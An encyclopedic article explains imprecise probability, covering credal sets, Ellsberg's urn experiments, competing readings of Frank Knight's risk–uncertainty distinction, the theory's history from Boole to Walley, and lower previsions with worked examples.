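# Imprecise probability, Knightian uncertainty and deep uncertainty

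## What a precise probability says, and where it seems to say too much

Imprecise probability is a family of theories of uncertain belief that do not require an exact probability for every proposition. They may instead use a range, a set of probability functions, or only comparisons such as "rain is likelier than snow". Statisticians, engineers, economists, computer scientists and philosophers work with these theories, mostly on questions where the evidence is thin or conflicting. Two terms from neighbouring fields overlap with this one. Economists distinguish risk, where people know the probabilities of the outcomes, from Knightian uncertainty, which is named after the economist Frank Knight and now means uncertainty that no single probability distribution represents. Policy analysts speak of deep uncertainty when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the model, the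 probabilities or the values at stake.

### The standard theory

All of these depart from the theory of precise probability, which begins with states. States are the ways the world could be, and exactly one of them is actual. A die roll has six states. A proposition is the set of states in which it is true, so "the roll is even" is the set {2, 4, 6}. A probability function gives every proposition a number from 0 to 1, with 1 for the set of all states and 0 for the empty set. If two propositions cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. For a fair die, p(even) = 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/2.

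Conditioning is the rule for learning. A person who learns E and nothing more replaces her probability for a hypothesis H with p(H and E)/p(E). If she learns that a fair die came up even, her probability for a six goes from 1/6 to (1/6)/(1/2) = 1/3. Expected value is the rule for valuing gambles, which are options whose payoff depends on which state is actual. Payoffs are in units of utility, a measure of how much the person values the result. A gamble's expected value is the sum of its payoffs in each state, each multiplied by the probability of that state. A gamble that yields 6 on a six and −1 on any other roll has an expected value of 6 × 1/6 − 1 × 5/6 = 1/6, so it is worth taking.

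Bayesians make this a theory of rational belief. A person's credence in a proposition is her degree of belief in it. On the standard Bayesian view, a rational person's credences form a single probability function, which she revises by conditioning and uses to pick the option with the highest expected value. One defence of the view appeals to betting. Suppose someone has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and credence 0.6 that it will not, and pays 0.6 for a bet on each, where the winning bet returns 1. She spends 1.2 and gets back 1, whatever the weather. Nobody can inflict such a sure loss on a person whose credences obey the probability rules. The argument is a good reason for credences to obey those rules, if a person has them. But it depends on the assumption that for every bet she has one exact price at which she would either buy or sell, and the critics reject that assumption.

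### Two coins with the same number

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of a rational person's credence that global mean surface temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. If the credence is 0.75, why not 0.75001 or 0.7497? Is the rise more or less likely than at least one head in two tosses of a fair coin, which has a probability of 3/4? On the standard view these questions always have answers, since any credence is above, below or equal to 3/4. A well-informed climate scientist might reasonably feel that she has no answer.

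Another complaint is that one probability can represent very different states of knowledge. Suppose a gambler has tossed a coin a thousand times and counted 500 heads. She also has a coin from a workshop that makes biased coins, and she has no idea which way it is biased. Her credence that the tested coin will land heads next time is 1/2. Her credence for the workshop coin is also 1/2, because she has no reason to favour heads over tails, but she has a thousand tosses as evidence for the first credence and almost no evidence for the second. Philosophers call the amount of evidence behind a probability its weight.

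Bayesians reply that the standard theory does distinguish the two coins, by how the gambler's credences respond to new tosses. Suppose she thinks that the workshop coin lands heads either three times in four or one time in four, and gives the two possibilities equal probability. Seeing it land heads once then raises her probability for heads on the next toss from 1/2 to 5/8, while the same result with the tested coin changes almost nothing. But she now needs exact credences about the bias itself, and it is unclear what in her evidence makes the two biases equally probable, or rules out a coin that lands heads six times in ten.

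Most of the alternatives build the difference into the credence from the start. The most common device is a credal set, a set of probability functions that together represent one state of belief. Every function in the gambler's set would give heads on the tested coin a probability close to 1/2, whereas the probabilities they give heads on the workshop coin might range from 1/4 to 3/4.

### Ellsberg's urn

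The difference between having a credal set and having one probability function matters in practice mainly if it can give people reason to act differently. The best-known case in which it may do so comes from the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg 1961) describes situations in which many reasonable people make choices that don't fit any probabilities. In the most famous of them, an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Each of four bets pays either the same prize or nothing, depending on the color of a ball drawn at random.

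| Bet | Red | Blue | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on red | prize | nothing | nothing | 1/3 |
| on blue | nothing | prize | nothing | between 0 and 2/3 |
| on "not red" | nothing | prize | prize | 2/3 |
| on "not blue" | prize | nothing | prize | between 1/3 and 1 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and many of the same people would rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". Both times they prefer the bet whose chance they know. If r, b and y are the probabilities of the three colours, someone who maximises expected value and prefers red to blue must have r > b. If she also prefers "not red" to "not blue", then b + y > r + y, and subtracting y from both sides gives b > r. No probability function satisfies both conditions. Her attitude to money cannot explain the choices either, because all four bets have the same prize and differ only in which colours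 win.

The statistician Leonard Savage had shown in 1954 that anyone whose preferences satisfy a set of axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility under a single probability function. Ellsberg's pattern violates one of these axioms, the sure-thing principle, which says that if two options pay the same in some state, that state should not affect the choice between them. A yellow ball pays nothing on either bet in the first pair and pays the prize on either bet in the second, so it should not affect either choice. Ellsberg presented the bets to colleagues at seminars and gave them time to reconsider. Some, such as the economist Paul Samuelson, kept to the axioms. Others, including Savage himself according to Ellsberg, saw the conflict and stood by their choices.

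Ellsberg called such situations ambiguous, and decision theorists still use "ambiguity" for cases where people do not know the probabilities of outcomes or know them only in part. The choices can be explained with a credal set in which every function gives red 1/3, while the values for blue run from 0 to 2/3. Someone who goes by the worst case then compares 1/3 with 0 in the first pair and 2/3 with 1/3 in the second, and chooses the bet with the known chance each time. This is one of several rules for choosing with a credal set, and it is more cautious than what Ellsberg had in mind. He thought his subjects acted as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates implied, without actually expecting the worst.

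### How common the pattern is

Ellsberg's own evidence was informal, but economists and psychologists have since run the experiment many times. Oechssler and Roomets (2014), in *A Test of Mechanical Ambiguity*, collected 40 studies in which the share of ambiguity-averse subjects ranged from 8% to 93%, with a mean of about 57%. Some of these subjects may only have been breaking a tie, since a person who thinks blue and yellow equally likely gives each colour a probability of 1/3 and loses nothing by taking the bet with known odds. In the studies that checked for a strict preference, the average share of ambiguity-averse subjects was 51%.

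The figure may still be too high, because a subject can have a Bayesian reason to avoid the unknown colour. If she suspects that the experimenter has filled the urn to save money, she is playing against an opponent, and if the experimenter gains whatever she loses, game theory recommends the cautious choice. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve (2012), in *How much ambiguity aversion?*, tried to remove this suspicion by using decks of cards, which they counted out in front of the subjects and shuffled by machine. They varied the proportion of red cards to find the point at which each subject switched between the known and the unknown bet. They had expected considerable ambiguity aversion, but the rule that treats the two unknown colours as equally likely predicted the choices substantially better than its rivals, and ambiguity aversion was a secondary effect. Charness, Karni and Levin (2013), in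 *Ambiguity attitudes and social interactions*, let subjects choose the events they would bet on, and also found that a large majority were neutral to ambiguity and only a few were averse.

Letting subjects pick a colour allays suspicion, but it also lets them remove the ambiguity. A subject who tosses a mental coin between blue and yellow has exactly a 1/3 chance of winning, whatever the urn contains. Oechssler and Roomets therefore assigned the colours and allowed each person a single decision. To rule out cheating, they had subjects hammer nails into a board, which became the back of a machine that sent rubber balls bouncing down into black and white bags. The count in the bags fixed the number of blue and yellow marbles in the urn, so even the experimenters could not know the mixture in advance. Only 9 of the 30 marbles were green, the known colour. A person who thought blue and yellow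 equally likely would expect 10.5 of each, and so would see green as the worse bet. Even so, 45.5% of 121 subjects bet on green. Of 53 others who never saw the machine and were told only that the mixture was unknown, 37.7% did. With groups of this size the difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that suspicion of the experimenter caused the aversion to ambiguity.

That result is stronger evidence against deliberate suspicion than against a habit of wariness. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The ambiguity aversion literature*, argued that people learn rules of thumb in ordinary life, where whoever offers a bet can often manipulate the odds, and misapply them in the laboratory. Such a habit can affect choices even when nobody believes the urn is rigged. Binmore and colleagues also cite an experiment in which ambiguity aversion rose once subjects were alerted to possible deceit,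 and they note that some studies find people mostly seek ambiguity when the stakes are losses instead of gains.

More recent work suggests that people differ in how they respond to unknown probabilities. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which 154 people repeatedly split a budget among three assets, each of which paid out in one of three states. One state had a known probability of 1/3, and the other two shared the remaining 2/3 in an unknown proportion. A single probability distribution better explained the choices of 44.8% of the subjects, and a model of ambiguity attitudes better explained those of 42.9%. Ambiguity aversion was only mild on average. The way people are asked also matters. In *What I Disbelieve* (Go and Anderson, 2026), people graded how strongly they disbelieved propositions about an Ellsberg urn, using whole numbers from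 0 upwards, and the paradoxical pattern was much weaker than with bets. Some of what Ellsberg noticed may therefore come from how people bet rather than what they believe, though whole-number grades could also hide a slight preference, because a person can give two colours the same grade.

The number of people who make these choices does not settle whether the choices are reasonable. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) objected in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, an earlier version of their paper, that anyone who accepts the choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists regard as absurd, such as avoiding information or letting irrelevant sunk costs affect a decision. Ellsberg's defence of the choices relies on people who understood the axiom and still chose to violate it.

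### A hidden number, no number, or several numbers

Suppose a forecast reads "between 0.2 and 0.6". This could describe three quite different situations.

The forecaster may have an exact credence, say 0.43, that she cannot identify by introspection, and a questionnaire may not elicit even what she does know about her own beliefs. Or she may have no exact credence at all. The philosopher Isaac Levi called a credence "imprecise" if its owner could not identify its exact value and "indeterminate" if it had none, and he thought the indeterminate kind was the interesting one. Most writers now use "imprecise" for both, a usage that goes back at least to the statistician Peter Walley's 1991 book. So present-day authors who defend imprecise credences are usually defending the kind Levi called indeterminate.

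Hesitation alone does not show whether a person's credence is inexact or is exact but unknown to her. Suppose someone has no preference between a bet on a certain election result and a bet on a fair coin, and we add a penny to the coin's prize. If she had judged the bets exactly equal, she should now prefer the coin, so if she still has no preference, she did not judge them equal. But a person with an exact credence that she cannot find might hesitate in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by the philosopher Katie Steele that Ellsberg's urn is more useful here. If the subject had a hidden exact probability for blue, some probability function would make her choices the best available, whether or not she could identify it. No such function exists for someone who prefers betting on red to blue and also prefers betting on "not red" to "not blue". Anyone who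 wants to defend those choices as rational therefore has to attribute to her a belief that is itself inexact.

The range may also come from several people. If three experts give 0.2, 0.45 and 0.6, each has a precise credence, and the spread describes the panel rather than anyone's state of mind. This is easy to miss because philosophers often explain a single person's credal set as a committee, with each probability function as one member's opinion. Someone who reads the experts' figures and cannot decide whom to trust may end up with an imprecise credence of her own, but she would need a reason to respond to their disagreement this way, and a precise Bayesian would tell her to average the figures instead.

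### Permitted or required

If some people lack exact credences, one may think this merely permissible, so that they are at no fault either way, or one may think it obligatory, at least when the evidence is poor. The philosopher Mark Kaplan defended the stronger position in 1983. He argued that exactness is the wrong ideal, since a person who assigns an exact probability to every hypothesis is "not giving evidence its due". He did not argue that exact credences are beyond human powers, which would leave open whether they are worth aiming at. Nor did he object to all exact credences. The evidence clearly supports one when, for example, a coin has a known bias.

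Precise Bayesians agree that real people don't have exact credences, but they attribute this to limited computing power and self-knowledge. They suppose that a reasoner without those limits would have an exact credence for everything. Defenders of imprecision reply that even this reasoner might not have one for the four-degree question, because the problem is the evidence, which more calculation would not improve.

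Ellsberg's urn supports, at most, the claim that imprecise probabilities are permissible. Samuelson and the others who kept to the axioms made no evident mistake, and Ellsberg thought the minority who preferred the ambiguous bets were no less reasonable than those who avoided them. An argument that imprecision is required would have to start from the evidence rather than from people's choices. It would have to establish that the thirty red balls warrant a credence of 1/3 in red, that nothing anyone knows about the other sixty warrants 1/3 in blue, and that a person who adopts 1/3 for blue anyway is making a mistake.

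## From Boole, Keynes and Knight to Walley

The idea that evidence may be too weak to determine an exact probability is much older than the theories built on it. In *The Laws of Thought* (1854), the English logician George Boole asked what someone who knows the probabilities of a few events can infer about the probability of another. Often she can infer only upper and lower limits. Suppose that 70% of days are windy and 60% are wet. At most 60% of days can be both, and at least 30% must be, since the two figures add up to 130%. The probability that a day is both windy and wet could therefore be anything from 0.3 to 0.6. If she multiplies 0.7 by 0.6 and answers 0.42, she is assuming without evidence that wind and rain are independent.

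Boole found a general method for calculating such limits. He also warned against treating probability as a measure of feeling. A hopeful man and a timid one can have very different expectations from the same information, and Boole saw no numerical standard for how strongly an expectation is felt.

### Keynes on probabilities without numbers

More data could narrow Boole's limits, but the economist John Maynard Keynes thought that some probabilities had no number at all. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) he took a probability to be a logical relation, the degree to which a body of evidence supports a conclusion, and he saw no reason why every such degree should be a number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* on theories of imprecise belief quotes his view that some pairs of probabilities cannot be compared, that with others we can tell which is greater but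 not by how much, and that numbers have a meaning only in a special type of case. For Keynes, that was a case with equally probable alternatives, like the faces of a die.

Keynes's best-known example is whether it will rain on a walk. The barometer is high, which counts against rain, but the clouds are black. He argued that rain may then be neither more likely than not, nor less likely than not, nor as likely as not. He drew probabilities as points on several paths from impossibility to certainty. Of two points on the same path, the one nearer certainty is the greater probability. Points on different paths generally cannot be compared, and only the points on one straight path have numerical values.

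Credal sets produce the same kind of gap. If some probability functions in a person's set give rain a higher probability than snow and others give it a lower one, she does not rank the two. The encyclopedia warns, though, that Keynes was writing about logical relations, not strength of belief, so it is unclear whether he would have accepted credal sets. His treatise also contains the classic discussion of the weight of evidence.

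### Knight's three kinds of probability

In the same year the American economist Frank Knight published *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (Knight, 1921), the book from which Knightian uncertainty takes its name. It grew out of his doctoral dissertation at Cornell, which won second prize in an essay competition in 1917. Knight wanted to explain why businesses make profits. In the economists' model of perfect competition they make none, because rivals bid against each other until prices equal costs. Some economists had explained real profits as a reward for taking risks. Knight thought that "risk" covered two different things, only one of which could give rise to profit.

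To separate them, he distinguished three kinds of probability. We can calculate an a priori probability from the set-up alone. If a die is perfect, each face has a probability of one in six, and Knight thought it would be ridiculous to throw it a few hundred thousand times to check. A statistical probability comes from counting. Nobody can calculate from general principles how many buildings will burn down in a year, but an insurer can look up how many burned down in past years. The count is useful only if the buildings are reasonably alike, and they are never as alike as throws of a die.

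Knight called the remaining kind an estimate. His example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory, who does some figuring but in the end forms an opinion of how the expansion would turn out. Nobody can calculate the probability that this opinion is wrong. Nor can anyone find it by counting similar cases, because the decision is so nearly unique that there are too few of them. Yet the manufacturer will usually have a view of how far to trust his opinion. Knight insisted that forming an estimate and judging its value are separate, and that people's actions depend as much on their confidence in an opinion as on how favourable the opinion is.

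Knight treated the difference between statistical probabilities and estimates as one of degree, since nothing is absolutely unique. One could count successful and unsuccessful factory extensions by defining similarity loosely enough, though he found it hard to imagine anyone relying on the result. He put life insurance close to the measurable end, because companies can select healthy people of the same age and occupation whose chances of death are nearly equal. At the other end he put Lloyd's policies covering businesses against a change in the date of a royal coronation, which he described as almost pure guesswork. He proposed the word "risk" for situations where people know how outcomes are distributed in a group of cases, and "uncertainty" for situations where they do not.

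### Why only uncertainty yields a profit

Knight took from the economist von Mangoldt the example of a champagne producer, some of whose bottles burst. Nobody knows which bottles will burst, but the proportion is practically constant, so the producer can treat the breakages as a cost, like wages, and pass it on to his customers. A firm with too few cases for a stable proportion can pool its risk with other firms through insurance and pay a fixed premium. Such a risk is a cost and leaves no profit. Change that follows known laws produces no profit either, because competitors would foresee it and adjust their bids.

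Uncertainty leaves room for profit. An entrepreneur hires workers, land and capital at rates fixed in advance, and sells the product later for whatever it fetches. His income is the difference. Knight argued that the hiring rates depend on what other entrepreneurs expect. If they all saw the venture's prospects as clearly as a successful entrepreneur does, they would bid up wages and rents until no surplus remained. So he earns a profit when his judgement is better than the one reflected in market prices, or when he is lucky.

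Profit is thus the return for bearing uncertainty that nobody can insure, but Knight did not think entrepreneurs earned it at a standard rate. As a class they can make a net loss, and he expected one in a population that combined low ability with high confidence. He expected their profits to be largest where both ability and initiative were scarce. He also thought that firms could turn some uncertainty back into risk. For example, a promoter who launches many companies expects most of them to disappoint and counts on a few conspicuous successes. Someone who knew exactly how reliable his own judgement was, and made enough decisions for his errors to cancel out, would no longer face uncertainty in Knight's sense.

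### Testing the readings

*Risk, uncertainty and prophet* (Rakow, 2010) notes that people commonly credit Knight with separating known chances from unmeasurable probabilities. Many economists have taken this to mean that there are no probabilities at all under uncertainty, and some lines in Knight's book encourage this reading. Knight says that the idea of an objectively measurable probability is "simply inapplicable" to business decisions. He also traces profit to human activities whose results nobody can anticipate, and says that "a probability calculation in regard to them is impossible and meaningless" (quoted by AIER, an American research institute).

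But Knight also says, of the manufacturer and people like him, that "a judgment of probability is actually made in such cases", a fact he thinks can hardly be overemphasised. The businessman expresses his confidence as a fraction, so many successes in so many trials, and regards it as he would any other probability. Knight suggests "objective probability" and "subjective probability" as alternative names for risk and uncertainty. In one of his examples, an urn holds three red balls for every black one. One man knows the proportions and another knows only that the urn holds both colours. Knight says that the second man, if he has to bet, "would have to act on the supposition that the chances are equal". People facing uncertainty lack objective probabilities but still have subjective ones, so the received reading is wrong to leave these out.

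In *Knight on Risk and Uncertainty*, LeRoy and Singell (1987) argued that Knight shared the modern view that people act as if they had subjective probabilities, and that by uncertainty he meant situations in which insurance markets collapse because of moral hazard or adverse selection. Moral hazard means that insured people tend to take less care, and adverse selection means that people who know they are bad risks tend to buy the most cover. Much of Knight's chapter on insurance fits this reading. He observes that premiums cover the losses even for the most unusual contingencies, so being unusual does not by itself make something uninsurable. Knight's manufacturer cannot insure his expansion partly because the result depends on his own decisions, which an outside insurer can neither describe objectively nor control. Knight calls the moral hazard in such cases "peculiarly obstinate".

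Still, Knight calls the typical business risk of this sort "uninsurable (because unmeasurable and this because unclassifiable)", so he treats the lack of insurance as a consequence of the lack of measurement. He also finds moral hazard in fire insurance, where restricting cover to the direct damage helps, although insurers have sorted buildings into thousands of classes and can measure the danger tolerably well. If moral hazard can accompany risks that insurers measure, it cannot be what makes a situation uncertain in his sense.

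Langlois and Cosgel (1993), in *Frank Knight on Risk, Uncertainty, and the Firm*, accept that Knight's businessmen have subjective probabilities, but they think LeRoy and Singell read him through the economics of their own day. In standard models of moral hazard and adverse selection, everyone agrees on what could happen. Sellers of used cars know more than buyers about which cars are bad, but both know what a bad car is. On Langlois and Cosgel's interpretation, people facing uncertainty don't know the classes into which outcomes fall. The entrepreneur must judge what might happen before judging how probable it is. People cannot write a simple contract about possibilities they have not agreed on, so firms take over from markets. Langlois and Cosgel rely on Knight's definition of estimates as cases with "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances", and they cite his remark that profit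 would disappear if people knew all the alternative possibilities and the probability of each.

They are right that judgement is at the centre of the book, but Knight's "instances" (throws of a die, buildings, business decisions) seem to be cases rather than outcomes. Classifying them means finding other cases enough like the present one to count. The manufacturer knows well enough what success or failure of the extension would mean, but he lacks a hundred similar extensions to compare it with. Knight also says that the first of the two judgements may itself be a judgement of probability, which fits badly with the idea that it is a survey of what might happen. He does mention occurrences that nobody had expected, but only as an item added for completeness to a list of five ways in which people differ when they face uncertainty.

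Townsend et al. (2024) likewise take true uncertainty to be about what is possible or impossible. They draw on Knight's other writings, some of them unpublished, so they may be right about the general direction of his thought even if the idea has a small place in his 1921 book. *The Limits of Numerical Probability*, an essay comparing Knight with the economist Ludwig von Mises, classifies Knight as a frequency theorist, someone who defines a probability as a proportion in a long series of cases. That is close to his account of fire insurance but does not fit his account of dice, since he held that a six "really" has one chance in six whatever happens in any particular number of throws. He also opposed writers who reduced a priori probabilities to frequencies.

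The reading that fits the most passages is that a person faces uncertainty, in Knight's sense, to the extent that there is no group of similar cases in which anyone could find the proportion that turn out well. He still has a degree of confidence and acts on it. Since similarity comes in degrees, so does uncertainty. This reading also makes sense of Knight's otherwise surprising remark that when only a single case is at stake, "there is no difference for conduct" between a measurable risk and an unmeasurable uncertainty. The difference appears only when someone can pool many cases and so turn an uncertain loss into a fixed cost.

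### How the term changed its meaning

None of these readings matches today's usage, in which a person under Knightian uncertainty has no single probability distribution and, in many economic models, is more cautious as a result. Knight's manufacturer has a single estimate, though a shaky one, and if he treats the decision as a one-off, he behaves as he would towards any other chance.

The change began when economists adopted the subjective theory of probability. If a probability is a person's own degree of belief, she can have one for anything, and a category of cases without probabilities looks empty. Langlois and Cosgel think this made it easy for economists to read Knight as denying probabilities and then to ignore him. They think the classic statement of this standard reading is probably in a 1976 textbook by Milton Friedman. Ellsberg's experiments gave the category new content by producing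 choices that no probability function fits. But his urn has little in common with the manufacturer's factory, because its possible outcomes are all known and insurance does not come up. Ellsberg's subjects also avoided bets with unknown odds, whereas Knight expected a man who did not know the mixture to treat the two colours as equally likely.

The economist Truman Bewley then named a formal model after Knight. His *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986) replaces the single probability distribution with a set of distributions and drops the assumption that a person can always rank two options. Knight's own 1921 book does not use such sets.

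Burgin (2014), in *Toward an Intellectual History of Uncertainty*, observes that economists who discuss radical uncertainty often invoke Knight's definition but rarely explore the rest of his argument. According to Bhide, in *Uncertainty and Enterprise*, the most lasting legacy of Knight's book seems to be its analysis of competition without uncertainty, which Knight had meant as a stepping stone. George Stigler, a student of Knight's and later a Nobel laureate, called that part enormously influential but found that the part on uncertainty lacked substantive structure.

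### From comparisons to credal sets

Knight plays little part in the history of the mathematical theories, which grew out of work on belief, evidence and betting. In 1940 the American mathematician Bernard Koopman published axioms for comparisons of the form "this proposition, given this evidence, is no more probable than that one, given that evidence". He then derived numbers by comparing propositions with equally likely alternatives. Suppose someone judges rain more likely than drawing a marked ticket from a box of ten with three marked, and less likely than drawing one from a box of ten with five marked. Her probability for rain then lies between 0.3 and 0.5, and she may have no judgement that narrows it further.

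I. J. Good, a statistician and wartime codebreaker at Bletchley Park, also started from comparisons and held that most subjective probabilities belong only to an interval of values. He pictured the mind as a black box that contains exact probabilities the person cannot inspect and produces judgements such as "X is more likely than Y". Good is often taken to have believed in these hidden numbers, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy it is unclear whether he meant them as part of a person's state of mind or only as an aid to calculation.

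In 1961 the British statistician Cedric Smith dropped the assumption of a single price from the betting argument for exact credences. Suppose a person would pay up to 0.4 for a bet that returns 1 if it rains, would sell that bet only for 0.6 or more, and would do neither at prices in between. Selling the bet on rain at 0.6 amounts to buying a bet on no rain at 0.4, so if she buys both bets she spends 0.8 and gets back 1. Nobody can guarantee her a loss, although she has no exact credence in rain.

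Arthur Dempster, an American statistician, arrived at upper and lower probabilities in a different way in the late 1960s, by considering evidence that points to a group of possibilities without favouring any member of the group. Glenn Shafer developed Dempster's work into a theory of evidence in a 1976 book. The theory's central notion is the belief function, which measures how far evidence supports a proposition. The support for a proposition and the support for its negation may add up to less than 1. The theory also includes a rule for combining separate bodies of evidence. Any belief function gives the lowest values of some set of probability functions, so in that respect it is a special case of a credal set.

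Two American philosophers, Henry Kyburg and Isaac Levi, both students of Ernest Nagel, developed theories of rational belief that do not require exact credences. Kyburg derived intervals from statistical knowledge, such as that between 60% and 70% of things of some kind have a certain property. In a 1974 paper and in *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980), Levi represented a person's credences by a credal set. He stressed that a credence can be indeterminate even after careful reflection, when the evidence makes any exact figure arbitrary.

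Levi also required the set to contain every weighted average of any two probability functions in it, because he saw the averages as possible ways of resolving the conflict between the two. This has the awkward consequence that an average can lose a judgment both functions share, such as independence. Suppose a person is torn between two opinions about a pair of machines. On one, each machine has a probability of 0.2 of failing, on the other 0.8, and on both the failures are independent. An equal mixture gives each machine a 0.5 probability of failing. It gives a double failure a probability of 0.34, the average of 0.04 and 0.64, where independence would require 0.25.

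The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti based probability on the price at which a person would either buy or sell a gamble, which he called her prevision. In a 1975 research report, the British researcher Peter Williams generalized this approach by letting the buying and selling prices differ. He worked out when a person's buying prices are consistent with one another, including prices for gambles that are called off unless some condition holds.

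In *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), the statistician Peter Walley brought buying prices, credal sets and belief functions together in one theory and built methods of statistical inference on it. The encyclopedia credits the book with much of the popularity of the term "imprecise probability", and says one could fairly describe a lot of recent philosophical work on the subject as footnotes to Walley.

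A research community formed around this work. The first ISIPTA symposium, a conference on imprecise probabilities and their applications, took place in 1999, and a learned society, SIPTA, followed in 2002. Its members study imprecise probabilities both as a model of belief and as a practical tool, for instance in statistics and data classification. Apart from Levi, Kyburg and their students, philosophers have had rather little to do with this community.

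## Sets of probabilities, lower previsions and desirable gambles

Walley's theory can describe a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions, by the prices she would pay for gambles, or by the collection of gambles she would rather have than not. These descriptions are not quite equivalent, though they look it in simple cases, because some differences in belief show up only in the collection of gambles.

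### Credal sets

Antonucci (2012), in *Imprecise Probability Theory*, uses the example of a football match between Spain and Italy, which Spain may win, draw or lose. If someone thinks a win is twice as probable as a draw, and a draw three times as probable as a loss, her probabilities must be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose Ana knows less about football and judges only that a win is at least as probable as a draw, and a draw at least as probable as a loss. Her credal set contains every probability function that agrees with both judgements. In the order win, draw, loss, these include (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and even (1, 0, 0), which makes a win for Spain certain.

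An event's lower and upper probabilities are the smallest and largest values that the functions in the set give it. For Ana, a win has a probability between 1/3 and 1, a draw between 0 and 1/2, and a loss between 0 and 1/3. The upper probability of an event always equals 1 minus the lower probability of its negation, because whichever function makes the event most probable makes its negation least probable. The lower probabilities of all events therefore determine the upper ones. For example, Ana's upper probability for a loss is 1/3, so her lower probability for "win or draw" is 2/3.

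Ana's set is convex, which means that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. One can picture each function as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for a sure win, a sure draw and a sure loss. Ana's set is a smaller triangle inside it, with corners at (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). These corners are the extreme points, the members that are not averages of other members. A gamble's expected value under an average of two functions is the average of its expected values under each, so its lowest and highest expected values over the set always occur at extreme points. Ana therefore needs to check only three functions, although her set contains infinitely many. With two outcomes, a convex set is an interval and has at most two extreme points, but with three or more outcomes there is no limit to their number.

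The whole large triangle represents complete ignorance about the match, giving each outcome the vacuous interval from 0 to 1. The single function (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) instead represents the definite opinion that the three outcomes are equally probable.

### Why intervals for events are not enough

The intervals do not fully describe Ana's beliefs. Suppose that Ben makes no comparisons between the outcomes and judges only that a win has a probability of at least 1/3, a draw at most 1/2 and a loss at most 1/3. His intervals for the three outcomes are the same as Ana's. Every other event is certain, impossible or the negation of one of these outcomes, so the two agree on the interval for every event. But Ben's credal set is larger. Consider a ticket that pays 1 if Spain wins, 2 for a draw and nothing for a loss.

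| Extreme point (win, draw, loss) | In Ana's set | In Ben's set | Expected value of the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | yes | yes | 1 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | yes | yes | 3/2 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | yes | yes | 1 |
| (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) | no | yes | 4/3 |
| (2/3, 0, 1/3) | no | yes | 2/3 |

Ben allows that a loss may be more probable than a draw, and Ana does not. The ticket is worth at least 1 under every probability function in Ana's set, but as little as 2/3 under some function in Ben's. This could not happen with precise probabilities, because the probabilities of events fix the expected value of every gamble. De Cooman and Miranda (2014) write in *Irrelevant and Independent Natural Extension for Sets of Desirable Gambles* that the early theories of imprecise probability dealt with events, and that later work by Smith, Williams and Walley made clear how much more a theory of gambles could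 express.

### Buying prices

A person's lower prevision for a gamble is the highest price at which she would buy it, and her upper prevision is the lowest price at which she would sell it. Ana would pay up to 1 for the ticket and sell it for 3/2 or more. An event's lower probability is the lower prevision of a bet that returns 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise.

Prices need not come from a credal set, and Walley set out two conditions that they should meet on their own. The weaker is that they avoid sure loss. Suppose a race has three horses, A, B and C, and a bettor will pay 0.7 for each of the bets "A or B", "A or C" and "B or C", where a winning bet returns 1. Exactly two of the bets win whichever horse comes first, so she spends 2.1 and gets back 2.

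Coherence is a stronger condition than avoiding sure loss, and Miranda (2025), in *Imprecise probabilities and belief functions*, gives lower probabilities that meet only the weaker one. In terms of the race, the bettor now pays at most 0.6 for each of the paired bets, 0.1 for a bet on A, 0.2 for B and 0.3 for C. Nobody can guarantee her a loss, since the probabilities (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) make every bet worth at least its price. But suppose she buys "A or B" and "A or C" for 1.2 in all. She gets back 2 if A wins and 1 otherwise, so she gains 0.8 or loses 0.2. A bet on A at a price of 0.2 has the same results. Her prices for the paired bets commit her to paying 0.2 for a bet on A, but her stated maximum is 0.1, so her prices are incoherent.

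When someone has a buying price for every gamble, those prices are coherent exactly when they follow three rules, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix*. The price of a gamble is never below its worst payoff. Multiplying the payoffs by a positive number multiplies the price by the same number. And the price of two gambles together is at least the sum of their separate prices. It can be more than the sum. Ana would pay 1/3 for a bet on a win and nothing for a bet on a draw, but 2/3 for a bet on "win or draw", because the probability function that is worst for one bet is not the worst for the other. If her buying and selling prices were the same for every gamble, the price of two gambles would equal the sum of their separate prices, and her prices would be the expected values of a single probability function, as in de Finetti's theory.

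The lower envelope theorem connects prices with credal sets. Prices avoid sure loss exactly when at least one probability function gives every gamble an expected value no lower than its price. They are coherent exactly when each price equals the lowest expected value that any such function gives the gamble. In the race, every function that satisfies the bettor's prices gives A at least 0.2, so a price of 0.1 is too low to be coherent. The theorem supports credal sets in much the same way as the betting argument supports exact credences, but it does not assume that each gamble has a single price, an assumption Smith had dropped.

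Exact prices determine one probability function, but several credal sets can produce the same buying prices. For example, a set containing only the three corners of Ana's triangle gives every gamble the same lowest expected value as the whole triangle. In general, a set has the same lower previsions as its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it.

The conditions also assume that payoffs are in utility, so that twice the payoff is twice as good. Money has this property only for small sums. Antonucci suggests lottery tickets instead, because the chance of winning grows in proportion to the number of tickets. *Nonlinear desirability theory* (2022) points out that the rules for adding and scaling prices do not hold in general if utility is not linear.

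### What stated judgements imply

People make a few judgements about gambles rather than pricing every one. Natural extension is the method for working out what these imply about all other gambles. It yields the smallest commitments that are coherent with those judgements.

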